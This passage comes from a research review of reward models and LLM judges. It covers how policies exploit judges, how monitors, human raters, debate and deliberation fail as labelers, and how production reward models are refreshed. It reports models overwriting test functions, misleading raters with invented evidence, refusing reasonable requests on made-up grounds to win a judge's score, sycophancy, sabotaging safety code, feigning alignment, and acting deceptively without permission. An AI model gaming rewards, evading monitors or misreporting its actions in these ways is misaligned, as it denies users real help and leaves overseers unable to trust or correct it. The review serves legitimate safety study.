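Judges may undervalue unusual work even before anyone hardens them. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories by people with 100 by language models. Human raters, who did not know which were which, gave the two groups similar creativity scores, 3.16 and 3.27. The language-model judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity and originality. For novelty, the judge gave the AI stories 4.90 and the human stories 4.20, while the human raters gave the AI stories 3.18 and the human stories 3.03.

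The judge's scores for all 11 qualities, including novelty and originality, tended to fall as the text became less predictable to the same model. Human ratings also fell slightly, so the judge's lower scores may partly reflect a reasonable preference for coherent writing. But the judge's surprise scores for the human-written stories were almost unrelated to the human ratings.

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a language model judged 150 movie plots by people and 150 by language models. A plot passed only if the judge rated it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. None of the AI plots passed, and only three of the human ones did. The study labeled the human plots creative and the AI plots not creative. By those labels, every approval was correct, but the judge rejected 98% of the creative plots. At that rate, it would approve one of the 50 good outcomes in the base-rate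 example. Because the labels depended only on who wrote the plots, some of the rejected human plots may not have been very creative.

The same approach did little better than chance on research papers. The judge passed 42% of papers accepted by a machine-learning conference and 35% of rejected ones. On a third task, about 20% of its verdicts contradicted one another when the researchers asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional".

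None of these studies measured the same judge before and after hardening. They show that a judge can be biased against unfamiliar outputs even before hardening, and penalizing those outputs further would probably strengthen the bias.

### RobustJudge's comparison of defenses

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured robustness and usefulness together in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. Their test system, RobustJudge, applies 15 kinds of attack and eight defenses to language-model judges. They compared the defenses on judges of machine translation, where the attacks were meant to raise the scores of poor translations.

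| Defense | Attacks that still succeed | Usefulness kept | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 60% | 100% | about 30% |
| Language model that looks for attacks | 27% | 67% | 30% |
| Filter for improbable text | 28% | 43% | 42% |
| Same filter, applied to short passages | 22% | 40% | 41% |
| Splitting words into different pieces | 17% | 30% | 44% |
| Formatting that separates instructions from answers | 60% | 84% | 38% |
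| Three ways of marking the answer or strengthening the instructions | 61% to 64% | 92% to 93% | 34% to 36% |

For the filters and the language-model detector, usefulness is the share of harmless answers they let through. For the other defenses, it is how well they preserve the judge's scores on clean answers. The combined risk is the average of the attack success rate and the share of usefulness lost.

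Li and colleagues conclude that no defense was best on all of robustness, usefulness and cost. The language-model detector had the lowest combined risk of the eight defenses, but it needs an extra model call for each answer. Their figures also imply a combined risk of about 30% with no defense, so by this measure none of the defenses clearly improved on doing nothing. The measure counts a successful attack and a lost harmless answer as equally bad. The detector would look much better if a successful attack counted as twice as bad.

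Of the defenses tested, the filters for improbable text come closest to penalizing unfamiliar outputs. They blocked more than half of the harmless translations, though the share varied widely between languages. Some of the translations were to or from Yoruba, which may look improbable to models that have seen little of it. The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the defenses, so attackers who do might succeed more often than the table shows.

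### Abstaining, and sending doubtful cases to others

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets a judge decide only when it is confident enough, and passes other cases to a stronger model. The user sets a target for agreement with people, and the method guarantees that level on the cases it decides. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed agreement above 80% while deciding almost 80% of the cases, even though some of its judges were much smaller models.

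This kind of guarantee requires labeled examples similar to the cases the judge will evaluate. Policy training breaks this condition because the policy's outputs change in response to the judge. Developers would have to collect new labels and reset the confidence threshold as training continued.

In the base-rate example, developers could accept everything the hardened judge approves and have people review the outcomes that only the original judge approves. If the original judge approves everything the hardened judge does, people would review about 105 outcomes, 20 of them good. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time would approve 18 of the good ones and about 9 of the bad ones. The total would be 38 good and 18 bad approvals, compared with 40 and 95 for the original judge. If the reviewers were right only 60% of the time, the total would be 32 good and 44 bad.

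Developers also have to decide what reward an output gets while it waits for review. A low reward has the same effect as rejecting it, and a high one trains the policy to produce doubtful outputs. Developers could avoid both problems by excluding these outputs from the policy's update until someone has reviewed them, though this would slow training.

### Scoring novelty separately from quality

Another remedy is to score each outcome separately for novelty and quality. Developers could then use the novelty score to choose outcomes for review without letting it lower the quality score. This would prevent the judge from rejecting an outcome only because it is new, but the quality score would still have to be accurate for new outcomes.

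The evidence suggests that judging quality is harder than recognizing novelty. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) asked five leading language models to find expressions in creative writing that people considered novel, and expressions that did not work in their context. It scored the models by F1, which combines the share of the right expressions a model finds with the share of its choices that are right, and where 100 is perfect. The models scored above 40 on novel expressions but below 20 on expressions that did not work. A judge like these could help point people to unusual outcomes, but it could not reliably identify the flawed ones.

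Developers could also change the training data so that unfamiliarity no longer predicts a bad label. In the calculation with a single feature for unfamiliarity, the weight is zero when people prefer the unfamiliar answer in half of the pairs. Adding pairs in which the unfamiliar answer is better would therefore counteract the bias from attack pairs. Explaining why an outcome is good or bad might help too, since chatbots improved when trained on the intent behind a request. There is no direct evidence from value judges for either method.

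Developers could also set aside good novel outcomes that people have approved after careful review, keep them out of training, and measure how many each new judge accepts. They could run this test alongside the archive of old exploits. Even 50 such outcomes would be enough to reveal a fall in the acceptance rate from 80% to 40%.

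## Who labels the outputs that fooled the judge

An archive of old exploits or a collection of good novel outcomes is only as reliable as its labels. Before developers can retrain a judge on an output that fooled it, someone has to decide that the judge was wrong. Most experiments so far have used a gold reward model, a known answer or the rules of a game to decide this, and the game models assume an oracle. No observation can settle the question for idealized approval, because it depends on the verdict people would reach after reflecting longer than anyone has. Developers therefore need a substitute labeler, which could be an automatic rule, human raters, a stronger model, a debate between models, or people who deliberate for much longer than usual.

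### The labeler's floor

Suppose a judge has 1,000 exploits and the labeler can recognize 700 of them. The other 300 look good to the labeler too. If each round of retraining removes half of the remaining recognizable exploits, 300 + 700 × (½)^n exploits are left after n rounds.

| Rounds completed | Exploits the labeler recognizes | Exploits it misses | Total | Share it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
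| 0 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 350 | 300 | 650 | 46% |
| 2 | 175 | 300 | 475 | 63% |
| 3 | 88 | 300 | 388 | 77% |
| 5 | 22 | 300 | 322 | 93% |
| 10 | 1 | 300 | 301 | over 99% |

A developer who has only the labeler's verdicts sees the count of exploits fall from 700 to almost nothing and may conclude that the judge is nearly unexploitable. But the true total never falls below 300, because the labeler misses that many. Extra rounds soon achieve very little, whereas a labeler that missed only 100 exploits would lower the minimum to 100.

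Retraining also changes which exploits a policy is likely to find. If the remaining exploits are all equally easy to reach, the chance that the next one also fools the labeler rises from 30% to over 99%. Kirchner and colleagues saw something similar in their prover-verifier game, where the errors that still fooled the verifier after many rounds were subtle.

The floor may be lower if patches generalize. If each round also removed 5% of the exploits that the labeler misses, about 180 of them would remain after ten rounds. Beigi and colleagues' results on transfer make this plausible for exploits that work in similar ways. But the floor could rise, because training on an exploit that the labeler marks as good makes the judge score similar outputs higher, as in Gauthier and colleagues' alignment collapse.

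### Automatic rules and imperfect monitors

An automatic rule, such as a program that runs tests on code, gives the same verdict every time, and flattery does not affect it, but it checks only what its designers thought to include. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to stop exploits during reinforcement learning, shows how quickly a policy can find a gap. The researchers rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for programs that passed a set of tests, but deliberately left a flaw that let the model's code replace the testing function. The untrained model exploited the flaw, or tried to, in only 0.09% of its answers. The model discovered the flaw within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end of training it was exploiting the flaw in 79% of its answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the testing function.

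The researchers could still measure the damage because they had a second set of tests that the policy could not alter. Nobody knows how to write even a first set of tests for idealized approval.

The benchmark also tested labelers that are sometimes wrong. A monitor flagged answers that seemed to exploit the flaw. One version used the true tests and made no mistakes, and the researchers flipped some of its labels to lower its accuracy to 90% or 70%. They also tried a probe, which is a small classifier that works on the model's activations, and a language model as monitor. They either subtracted the value of a correct solution from the reward of each flagged answer (a penalty) or left flagged answers out of the training update (screening).

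With a perfect monitor, the exploit rate was about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both policies also became better at coding than one trained without the flaw. With less accurate monitors, the penalty prevented exploits better than screening did but hurt coding ability more, because it also punished honest answers. A penalty based on the 90%-accurate monitor left an average exploit rate of 15%, because one of the three runs learned the exploit.

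A little algebra shows why a monitor that is usually right can still fail. Let R be the reward for passing the tests and P the penalty. The monitor flags a share c of exploits and a share f of honest answers, and honest attempts succeed with probability s. An exploit earns R − cP on average and an honest attempt earns sR − fP, so honest work pays better only if

(c − f) × P > (1 − s) × R.

In the benchmark, the penalty P equaled the reward R. If a monitor is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, c − f is 0.8, and the policy must solve more than 20% of the problems honestly before honest attempts earn more reward than exploits. At 70% accuracy, it must solve more than 60%. A larger penalty lowers both thresholds. The researchers described the same failure in a run where exploits took over, in which the penalty was too small to bring the average reward for an exploit below that of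 an ordinary attempt.

The language-model monitor was right only about half the time during training, but a penalty based on it still gave some protection. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of the exploits, but with many false alarms and weaker coding performance. For a value judge, a false alarm would mean labeling a good outcome as an exploit.

Flipping labels at random makes a monitor less accurate, but its mistakes are impossible to predict, so a policy cannot learn to cause them. Real labelers' mistakes follow patterns. In the runs where exploits took over despite a probe or a language-model monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs, the policy's answers became unusually long, and the language-model monitor was less accurate on long answers. The researchers had too few runs to be sure the policy was evading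 the monitor. If it was, tests with random errors underestimate the harm that an imperfect labeler does.

### Human raters

People can judge things that no rule covers, but training can make a policy better at fooling them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models of 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. In one task, the models answered questions about a long passage and argued for their answers. The researchers trained policies for this task against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and one to general comparisons of chatbot answers. In the other task, the models wrote programs and were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

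The researchers then hired 35 people to check the answers about the passages and 10 students to check the programs. Raters had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the policy before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Increase in outputs that raters approved | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
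|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The policies' correctness hardly improved. The raters put in at least as much effort after the policies were trained as before, spending slightly longer on the programs and writing slightly more tests for them. The trained policy's wrong programs could pass all of a rater's three to five tests, while the untrained policy's typically failed the first. The trained policy's code was also harder to read, so the raters relied more on their tests. For the passages, the policy learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence.

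The policies trained against a judge or a simple rule that approximated human ratings, not against these raters, but what they learned also misled the raters. In the floor example, the number of missed exploits would therefore grow during training. On the programming task, a labeler like these raters would miss 296 of every 1,000 wrong programs at the start of training and 479 at the end.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true score. When wrong, these policies misled people much less often, so most of the problem seems to come from flaws in the reward. A probe similar to one that detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly did little better than chance on the policies trained with the flawed reward. A detector that works on planted deception may therefore be useless against errors that training has accidentally made persuasive.

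Giving raters more time might help. The correct answers for the passages came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers could evidently do better than raters limited to three minutes. Wen and colleagues did not test raters with more time or more expertise against the trained policies. The kind of exploit also matters, since people recognized most of the crude answers that Bukharin and colleagues' attackers produced. Human raters are probably good at labeling crude exploits like those and much worse at labeling polished ones.

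### A stronger model

Developers can also have a larger model check a smaller judge's mistakes, which is faster than using people and avoids fatigue. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a policy trains long enough against a judge that has learned from such a model. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. The researchers trained judges of 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some judges gave a score directly, while the reasoning judges first wrote an analysis, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold model's analyses.

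Policies trained against the direct judges overoptimized, as usual. Larger judges only delayed the overoptimization, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Policies trained against the reasoning judges did far better. Their gold scores kept rising, and rose quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these policies and found that it had learned to exploit the gold model as well. Every answer refused a reasonable request on invented grounds and added text vouching for the refusal. The researchers rewrote the gold model's instructions several times to warn against this pattern, but it still gave the answers high scores.

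The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which was not used in the training. On a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. It won only 39% on a harder set of prompts, but a policy trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs won 86% there. The policies that started from two other models did worse on this benchmark, so the transfer may depend on the starting model.

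If a developer had used gpt-oss-120b to relabel this policy's outputs, it would have marked the exploits as excellent, and retraining on those labels would have reinforced them. The most likely explanation is that the judge picked up the gold model's weaknesses by copying its reasoning, so the policy could learn them from the judge. Policies trained against reasoning judges that had not copied that reasoning overoptimized like the others, which supports this explanation, but Liu and colleagues did not test it directly.

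This result also weakens the evidence from several earlier experiments on ensembles and retraining, which count a method as successful if a gold model's score stops falling. Here the gold score rose while the answers became useless. Agreement with the gold model on ordinary answers did not predict this either. A 14-billion-parameter direct judge with written scoring criteria agreed with the gold model about as well as the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 and 89.3, where 100 is perfect), yet the policies trained against them behaved quite differently.

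Stronger models now exist and might recognize this exploit. But judges fail in similar ways even when nobody has trained a policy against them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that automated judges of harmful text often did little better than chance on text that differed from what they had been tested on.

### Debate

In a debate, a second model looks for flaws in an output and argues against it, and the judge weighs both before deciding. The hope is that checking a flaw is easier than finding it, so a weak judge with a strong critic can label outputs that it could not label alone. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, not for training.

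The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The policy wrote a solution and then, with a different prompt, a critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If a share r of the votes favored the solution, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r. Critiques lost reward if they exceeded a length limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words across runs.

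| Training signal | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge considers the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge considers the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the plain judge and the correct answers. It raised peak accuracy by only about two points, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak, whereas without debate it fell as training went on. This stability matters for a value judge because a developer without true scores cannot tell when to stop training.

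The plain judge's verdicts also became less informative during training. By 30% of the way through, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained text posing as the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed stable for much longer.

However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques became very long and won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Some critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticize only serious flaws, but because they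 were rewarded for winning, they ended up quibbling over the wording of the problem, just like critics instructed to attack.

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Critics now invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted both. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to that of the stronger judge without a reply, even though the replies relied heavily on emphatic and accusatory language.

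In another experiment, a critic trained on the correct answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but learned only slowly to persuade the judge of the truth. So a model may be able to identify an exploit and still fail to convince the labeler, and a stronger critic alone would not solve this problem.

Debate is a promising way to reduce the skill a labeler needs, but the evidence comes from problems where the judge can check for flaws such as a skipped step or an arithmetic error. In a dispute about values, a critic might say that a proposed outcome disregards people's freedom, and the solver might reply that the people affected would come to welcome it. The judge would have to know which side better-informed people would take. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive arguments may be much harder to distinguish from sound ones in such cases. They also mention a similar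 experiment by another group, in which accuracy rose but critics increasingly exploited the judge.

In a blog post about the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. They propose that people design the rules of the debate, audit its results and revise the rules, instead of labeling outputs directly. But an audit still needs someone who can recognize a wrong result, so the labeling problem remains for a smaller number of cases.

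### Longer deliberation

The most direct substitute for idealized approval is having people reflect for longer. Developers could give a group of thoughtful people weeks to study an outcome, with expert advice and access to opposing arguments. But if each label took 40 hours of work, labeling the roughly 1,000 attack pairs that Bukharin and colleagues added in a round would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. Deliberation could supply a few trusted labels for checking a faster labeler, but not most of the training data.

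More reflection also may not bring people closer to the right verdict. Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), points out that machine-learning systems often fail on unusual inputs and on inputs chosen to fool them, and sees no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their values in a narrow range of situations, and an AI system that sincerely tries to help them could take them outside it, for example by offering options that are irresistible to one part of a person's motivation, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. In effect, a policy that searches for outcomes people approve of is also searching for ways to exploit them.

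Dai also considers systems that try to change people's values. He thinks people are more vulnerable to having their values distorted than a system with a simple goal is, because their values are complicated and they have doubts about morality. A policy trained only to raise a judge's score has a simple goal.

Whether longer deliberation helps a group depends on how often it corrects errors and how often it creates them. Suppose each new argument has a 1% chance of turning a correct verdict into a wrong one, and a 10% chance of turning a wrong verdict into a correct one. After many arguments, the group is wrong about 1/(1 + 10), or 9%, of the time. If both chances are 1%, it ends up wrong half the time, however long it deliberates. If the group started out wrong 30% of the time, deliberation would help in the first example and do harm in the second. Arguments written by a policy that benefits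 from a particular verdict could easily shift the balance towards the second example.

Measuring these rates requires knowing which changes of mind were improvements. Moral discovery and successful manipulation can look the same from outside. In both cases, people hear new arguments, change their minds, and afterward endorse the change, so their endorsement can't show which one happened.

How the change came about provides some evidence. We can ask whether someone chose the arguments for their accuracy or their effect, whether people heard the best objections, and whether they would still accept the conclusion if they knew how the arguments were chosen. These tests would catch many cases of manipulation. But a person may also reach a true conclusion through a biased source, and deciding which influences are legitimate is itself a moral judgment that people might revise on reflection.

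Some people would check theories against strong intuitions. If a theory of society concludes that a whole class of people must die, they would treat the feeling that this is monstrous as better evidence than the theory. Others trust reflection more, since ordinary intuitions have supported terrible practices. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. Dale and Saad argue that solving the alignment problem requires dealing with these arguments carefully. If the arguments succeed, careful and unmanipulated people may still give wrong labels, and the minimum error in the labels includes mistakes that people share.

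A defender of idealized approval can reply that idealized people would control their own reflection. They could choose which experiences to have and which arguments to hear, and refuse to listen to a policy with an interest in the result. This answers part of Dai's worry as it applies to the definition. It is less useful to actual labelers, who have limited time and may need a policy's help to understand the outcomes it proposes.

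### Whether imperfect labels could be enough

Hardening a judge might not require labels of absolute quality. A reward model learns from pairs, so the labeler only has to mark the exploit as worse than an honest alternative. People can often agree on that without agreeing on what would be ideal. For instance, they may be unsure which of two good futures they would prefer after long reflection, but confident that both are better than one that hides great suffering. A judge trained only on such clear comparisons would be unreliable on close ones, but errors on close comparisons do less damage.

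This reply works best when the labeler knows what each outcome contains, which a good exploit conceals. The experiments also give little reason to think that comparisons are inherently harder to exploit. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once, the policy exploited the judge faster than when it saw one at a time. In Liu and colleagues' study, training with the pairwise reasoning judge produced the policy that fooled GPT-4.1 most successfully.

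Agreement between independent labeling procedures is another possible substitute for ground truth. If two labelers each miss 30% of 1,000 exploits and their mistakes are independent, both would miss only 9%, which would lower the floor on undetected exploits from 300 to 90. Their overlap could also help estimate the total number of exploits, including those both missed. If each finds 700 and both find 490 of the same ones, the estimate is 700 × 700 / 490, or 1,000.

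Some evidence suggests that agreement among a model's repeated checks can replace reference answers. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had one language model check each step of a mathematical solution 16 times and took the majority verdict. The majority verdicts matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Judges trained on the majority labels scored 67.5 out of 100 at finding errors, slightly better than the 66.4 for judges trained on labels from a model that had the correct answers. The reference answers could mislead the labeling model, which tended to accept flawed steps when the final answer was right.

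But agreement failed as a reward in another run, where Rahman and colleagues treated the most common answer among the policy's own 16 solutions as correct. This worked at first, but after 150 steps the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. It could produce agreement without being right because it wrote all the solutions being compared. A value judge would need procedures that the policy cannot influence, such as separate groups of people who use different methods and do not see the policy's arguments.

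Even then, their mistakes might overlap, as they do in ensembles of judges. Suppose two labelers each miss 300 of 1,000 exploits, and 200 of these are the same. Together they recognize 800, including 600 that both recognize. The overlap formula estimates the total as 700 × 700 / 600, or about 817, which implies that they both missed only 17 exploits instead of 200. The policies in Wen and colleagues' study fooled people after training against an approximation of human ratings, and Liu and colleagues' policy fooled a judge it had never trained against. Both results suggest that the exploits a policy finds are more likely than average to fool several labelers at once.

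Developers can still use disagreement between the two procedures to choose which outputs to examine more closely. In the example, this would flag 200 exploits, but the 200 that both labelers miss would enter the data labeled as good.

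## Observed practice: retraining reward models in production

Since at least 2022, chatbot companies have retrained their reward models on fallible judgments from contractors, users and other language models. Their policies are larger than those in most experiments, and their users run into failures that researchers did not think to test for. But most published accounts come from the companies themselves.

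### Anthropic's weekly refreshes

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an early assistant built at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with 52-billion-parameter models and chose between two answers at each turn. The researchers trained reward models on these choices, then trained policies against the reward models.

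The researchers tested how long a policy could train before it began to exploit its judge. They split the comparisons in half, trained one judge on each half, and trained a policy against the first judge while the second also scored its answers. The two judges agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second. Larger judges were harder to exploit. The same crowdworkers had supplied both halves of the data, so the test could not reveal mistakes that both judges shared.

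Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to a lack of data on very good answers. Early models seldom wrote any, so the judge had few comparisons to learn from in the high-scoring range that policy training was moving toward. Roughly every week, they had crowdworkers compare answers from the best current policy, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new judge and a new policy. They proposed to repeat the process indefinitely.

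Judging became harder as the answers improved. The final judge agreed with people's preferences on 74% of test pairs from the early models, 70% from models that used best-of-n selection, and 67% from the refreshed policies. Reinforcement learning also made the policies' answers less varied. Wolf and colleagues later saw the same problem in a controlled study of repeated retraining. Bai and colleagues partly compensated by collecting data from several versions of the policy at once.

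This record includes a controlled experiment, which is rare in production. The researchers trained one judge on about 44,000 comparisons from the early models, and another on an equally large set drawn evenly from the early models, the best-of-n models and the refreshed policies. They then trained a policy against each judge with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data, so fresh comparisons helped even when the total stayed the same. However, this was a single pair of runs, and the raters were the same kind of people who had labeled the training data, so a policy that had learned to please them without being more useful would also have won.

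Some early policies in this project answered anything remotely sensitive by recommending therapy or professional help, a failure that resembles the wrong rejections hardening can cause. To collect data on harmful answers, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of its two replies. The judge therefore learned what to avoid but had little data on thoughtful replies to difficult requests, so a refusal was enough to earn a high score. The researchers partly solved the problem by including more ordinary requests in policy training, but this did not supply the data the judge lacked. They planned to collect that data by asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead.

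### Five versions of Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, gives a similar reason for refreshing its reward models. Each improvement to the policy moved its answers away from those the reward models had seen, so Meta collected new comparisons every week using its latest models, ending with more than 1.4 million. It trained five successive versions of the policy.

Meta used two judges, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety judge set the policy's reward if the prompt had a risk tag or the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness judge set it. On test data, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. The rest could still earn a good helpfulness score if the prompt had no tag.

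Annotators also recorded how much better they thought the preferred answer was. Each judge's accuracy on its own test set depended heavily on this.

| Annotators' rating of the preferred answer | Helpfulness judge correct | Safety judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

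On the closest pairs, the judges did little better than chance. People also agreed less often on these pairs, so better judges could remove only part of the error. As a policy improves and its answers become more alike, more of its pairs probably fall into the lower rows.

Meta's policies also showed a form of forgetting. Up to the third version, Meta trained each policy only on the highest-scoring answers from the previous version. The third version was better overall than its predecessors but worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports, without giving figures, that this solved the problem. The policy's training data had narrowed, not the judge's, but the same remedy worked best for Wolf and colleagues' judges.

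To check for overoptimization, Meta scored its policies with a second, more general reward model trained on public preference data. The two models' scores did not diverge, and Meta suggested that the regular refreshes might be the reason. But its main reward models were also trained partly on public preference data, so the second model may have shared some of their errors.

Meta's reward models gave Llama 2 a larger lead over ChatGPT than GPT-4 or human raters did. GPT-4 still preferred the latest version more than 60% of the time. Human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and rated the rest as ties, so Llama 2 won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The people and the models judged different sets of prompts, which may explain some of the gap. Still, we would expect this order if the policy had learned to score slightly better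 with its own reward models than with people.

A judge can also go out of date when its developer changes the rules. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that human labels may no longer apply after a change in safety policy. Since GPT-4, the company has therefore used graders that check answers against short written statements, such as whether a refusal contains a brief apology or a judgmental remark. Developers can edit these statements without collecting new labels.

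### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By April 27, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

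A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company combines many reward signals with different weights during reinforcement learning. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI initially judged that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

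A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while user approval scores them 0.5 and 1.5. Three separate changes each move 0.15 of the total weight from the primary signal to user approval.

| Changes made | Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
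| Two | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Three | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

If a developer tested each of the three changes alone or in pairs, the honest answer would win every time. With all three, the policy learns to flatter, although neither judge has changed. A developer who hardens one judge therefore also needs to check the combined reward, because other signals can outweigh the fix.

Before the release, the results looked good both in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new reward signal relied on much the same evidence, so a policy that had learned to win approval by flattery would also do well in the trial. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it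 because the users in the trial liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The company promised to add sycophancy tests, treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. Users had rewarded the sycophancy, so relabeling the update's answers by user approval would have strengthened the exploit.

### Exploits with wider effects

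Exploits in programming tasks are less visible to the public but may do more damage to the policy. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment with programming environments from the company's own training that they knew could be exploited. They first trained a model further on ordinary documents mixed with 1% synthetic ones, such as invented papers and blog posts, that described the weaknesses. This made the model likely to try the exploits occasionally. At that point it did so less than 1% of the time, and it did not score significantly worse than before on tests of misaligned behavior.

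Reinforcement learning then taught the model to use the exploits regularly. It also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. For example, it sometimes pretended to share its trainers' aims or tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but the problems persisted when it worked on longer tasks with tools. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting, the bad behavior spread much less, even though the model kept exploiting the tests.

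Wang and colleagues interpret results of this kind as evidence that the policy learns, in general, to treat its evaluator as separate from the task. If they are right, closing an exploit after a policy has learned it may not undo the effects, which is another reason to restart the policy after each repair. The experiment does not show how often this happens in commercial training, because the researchers deliberately taught the model about the weaknesses.

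Longer tasks have also exposed failures that testing missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods on difficult problems. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions of kinds that the existing tests did not cover. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring that covered whole tasks, and restored limited access. This was the patching cycle applied to a whole product, and the repair began only after someone had recognized the failures.

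### Changes from one model generation to the next

If patching made exploits rarer, we might expect newer models to cheat less often on the same test. Developers claim that their newer models cheat less, but they change their tests along with their models. OpenAI writes in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that it trained GPT-5 to deceive, cheat and "hack problems" less than earlier models, but that the measures are imperfect.

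The same work includes a comparison that used the same measure throughout. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, trained two models to read and reason about written principles against covert action before doing a task. Covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained. The researchers also warned that a model may behave well because it has become better at recognizing tests. Any fall in a published rate of reward hacking could have a similar explanation.

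In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was more deceptive about which actions it had taken and more often went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model again.

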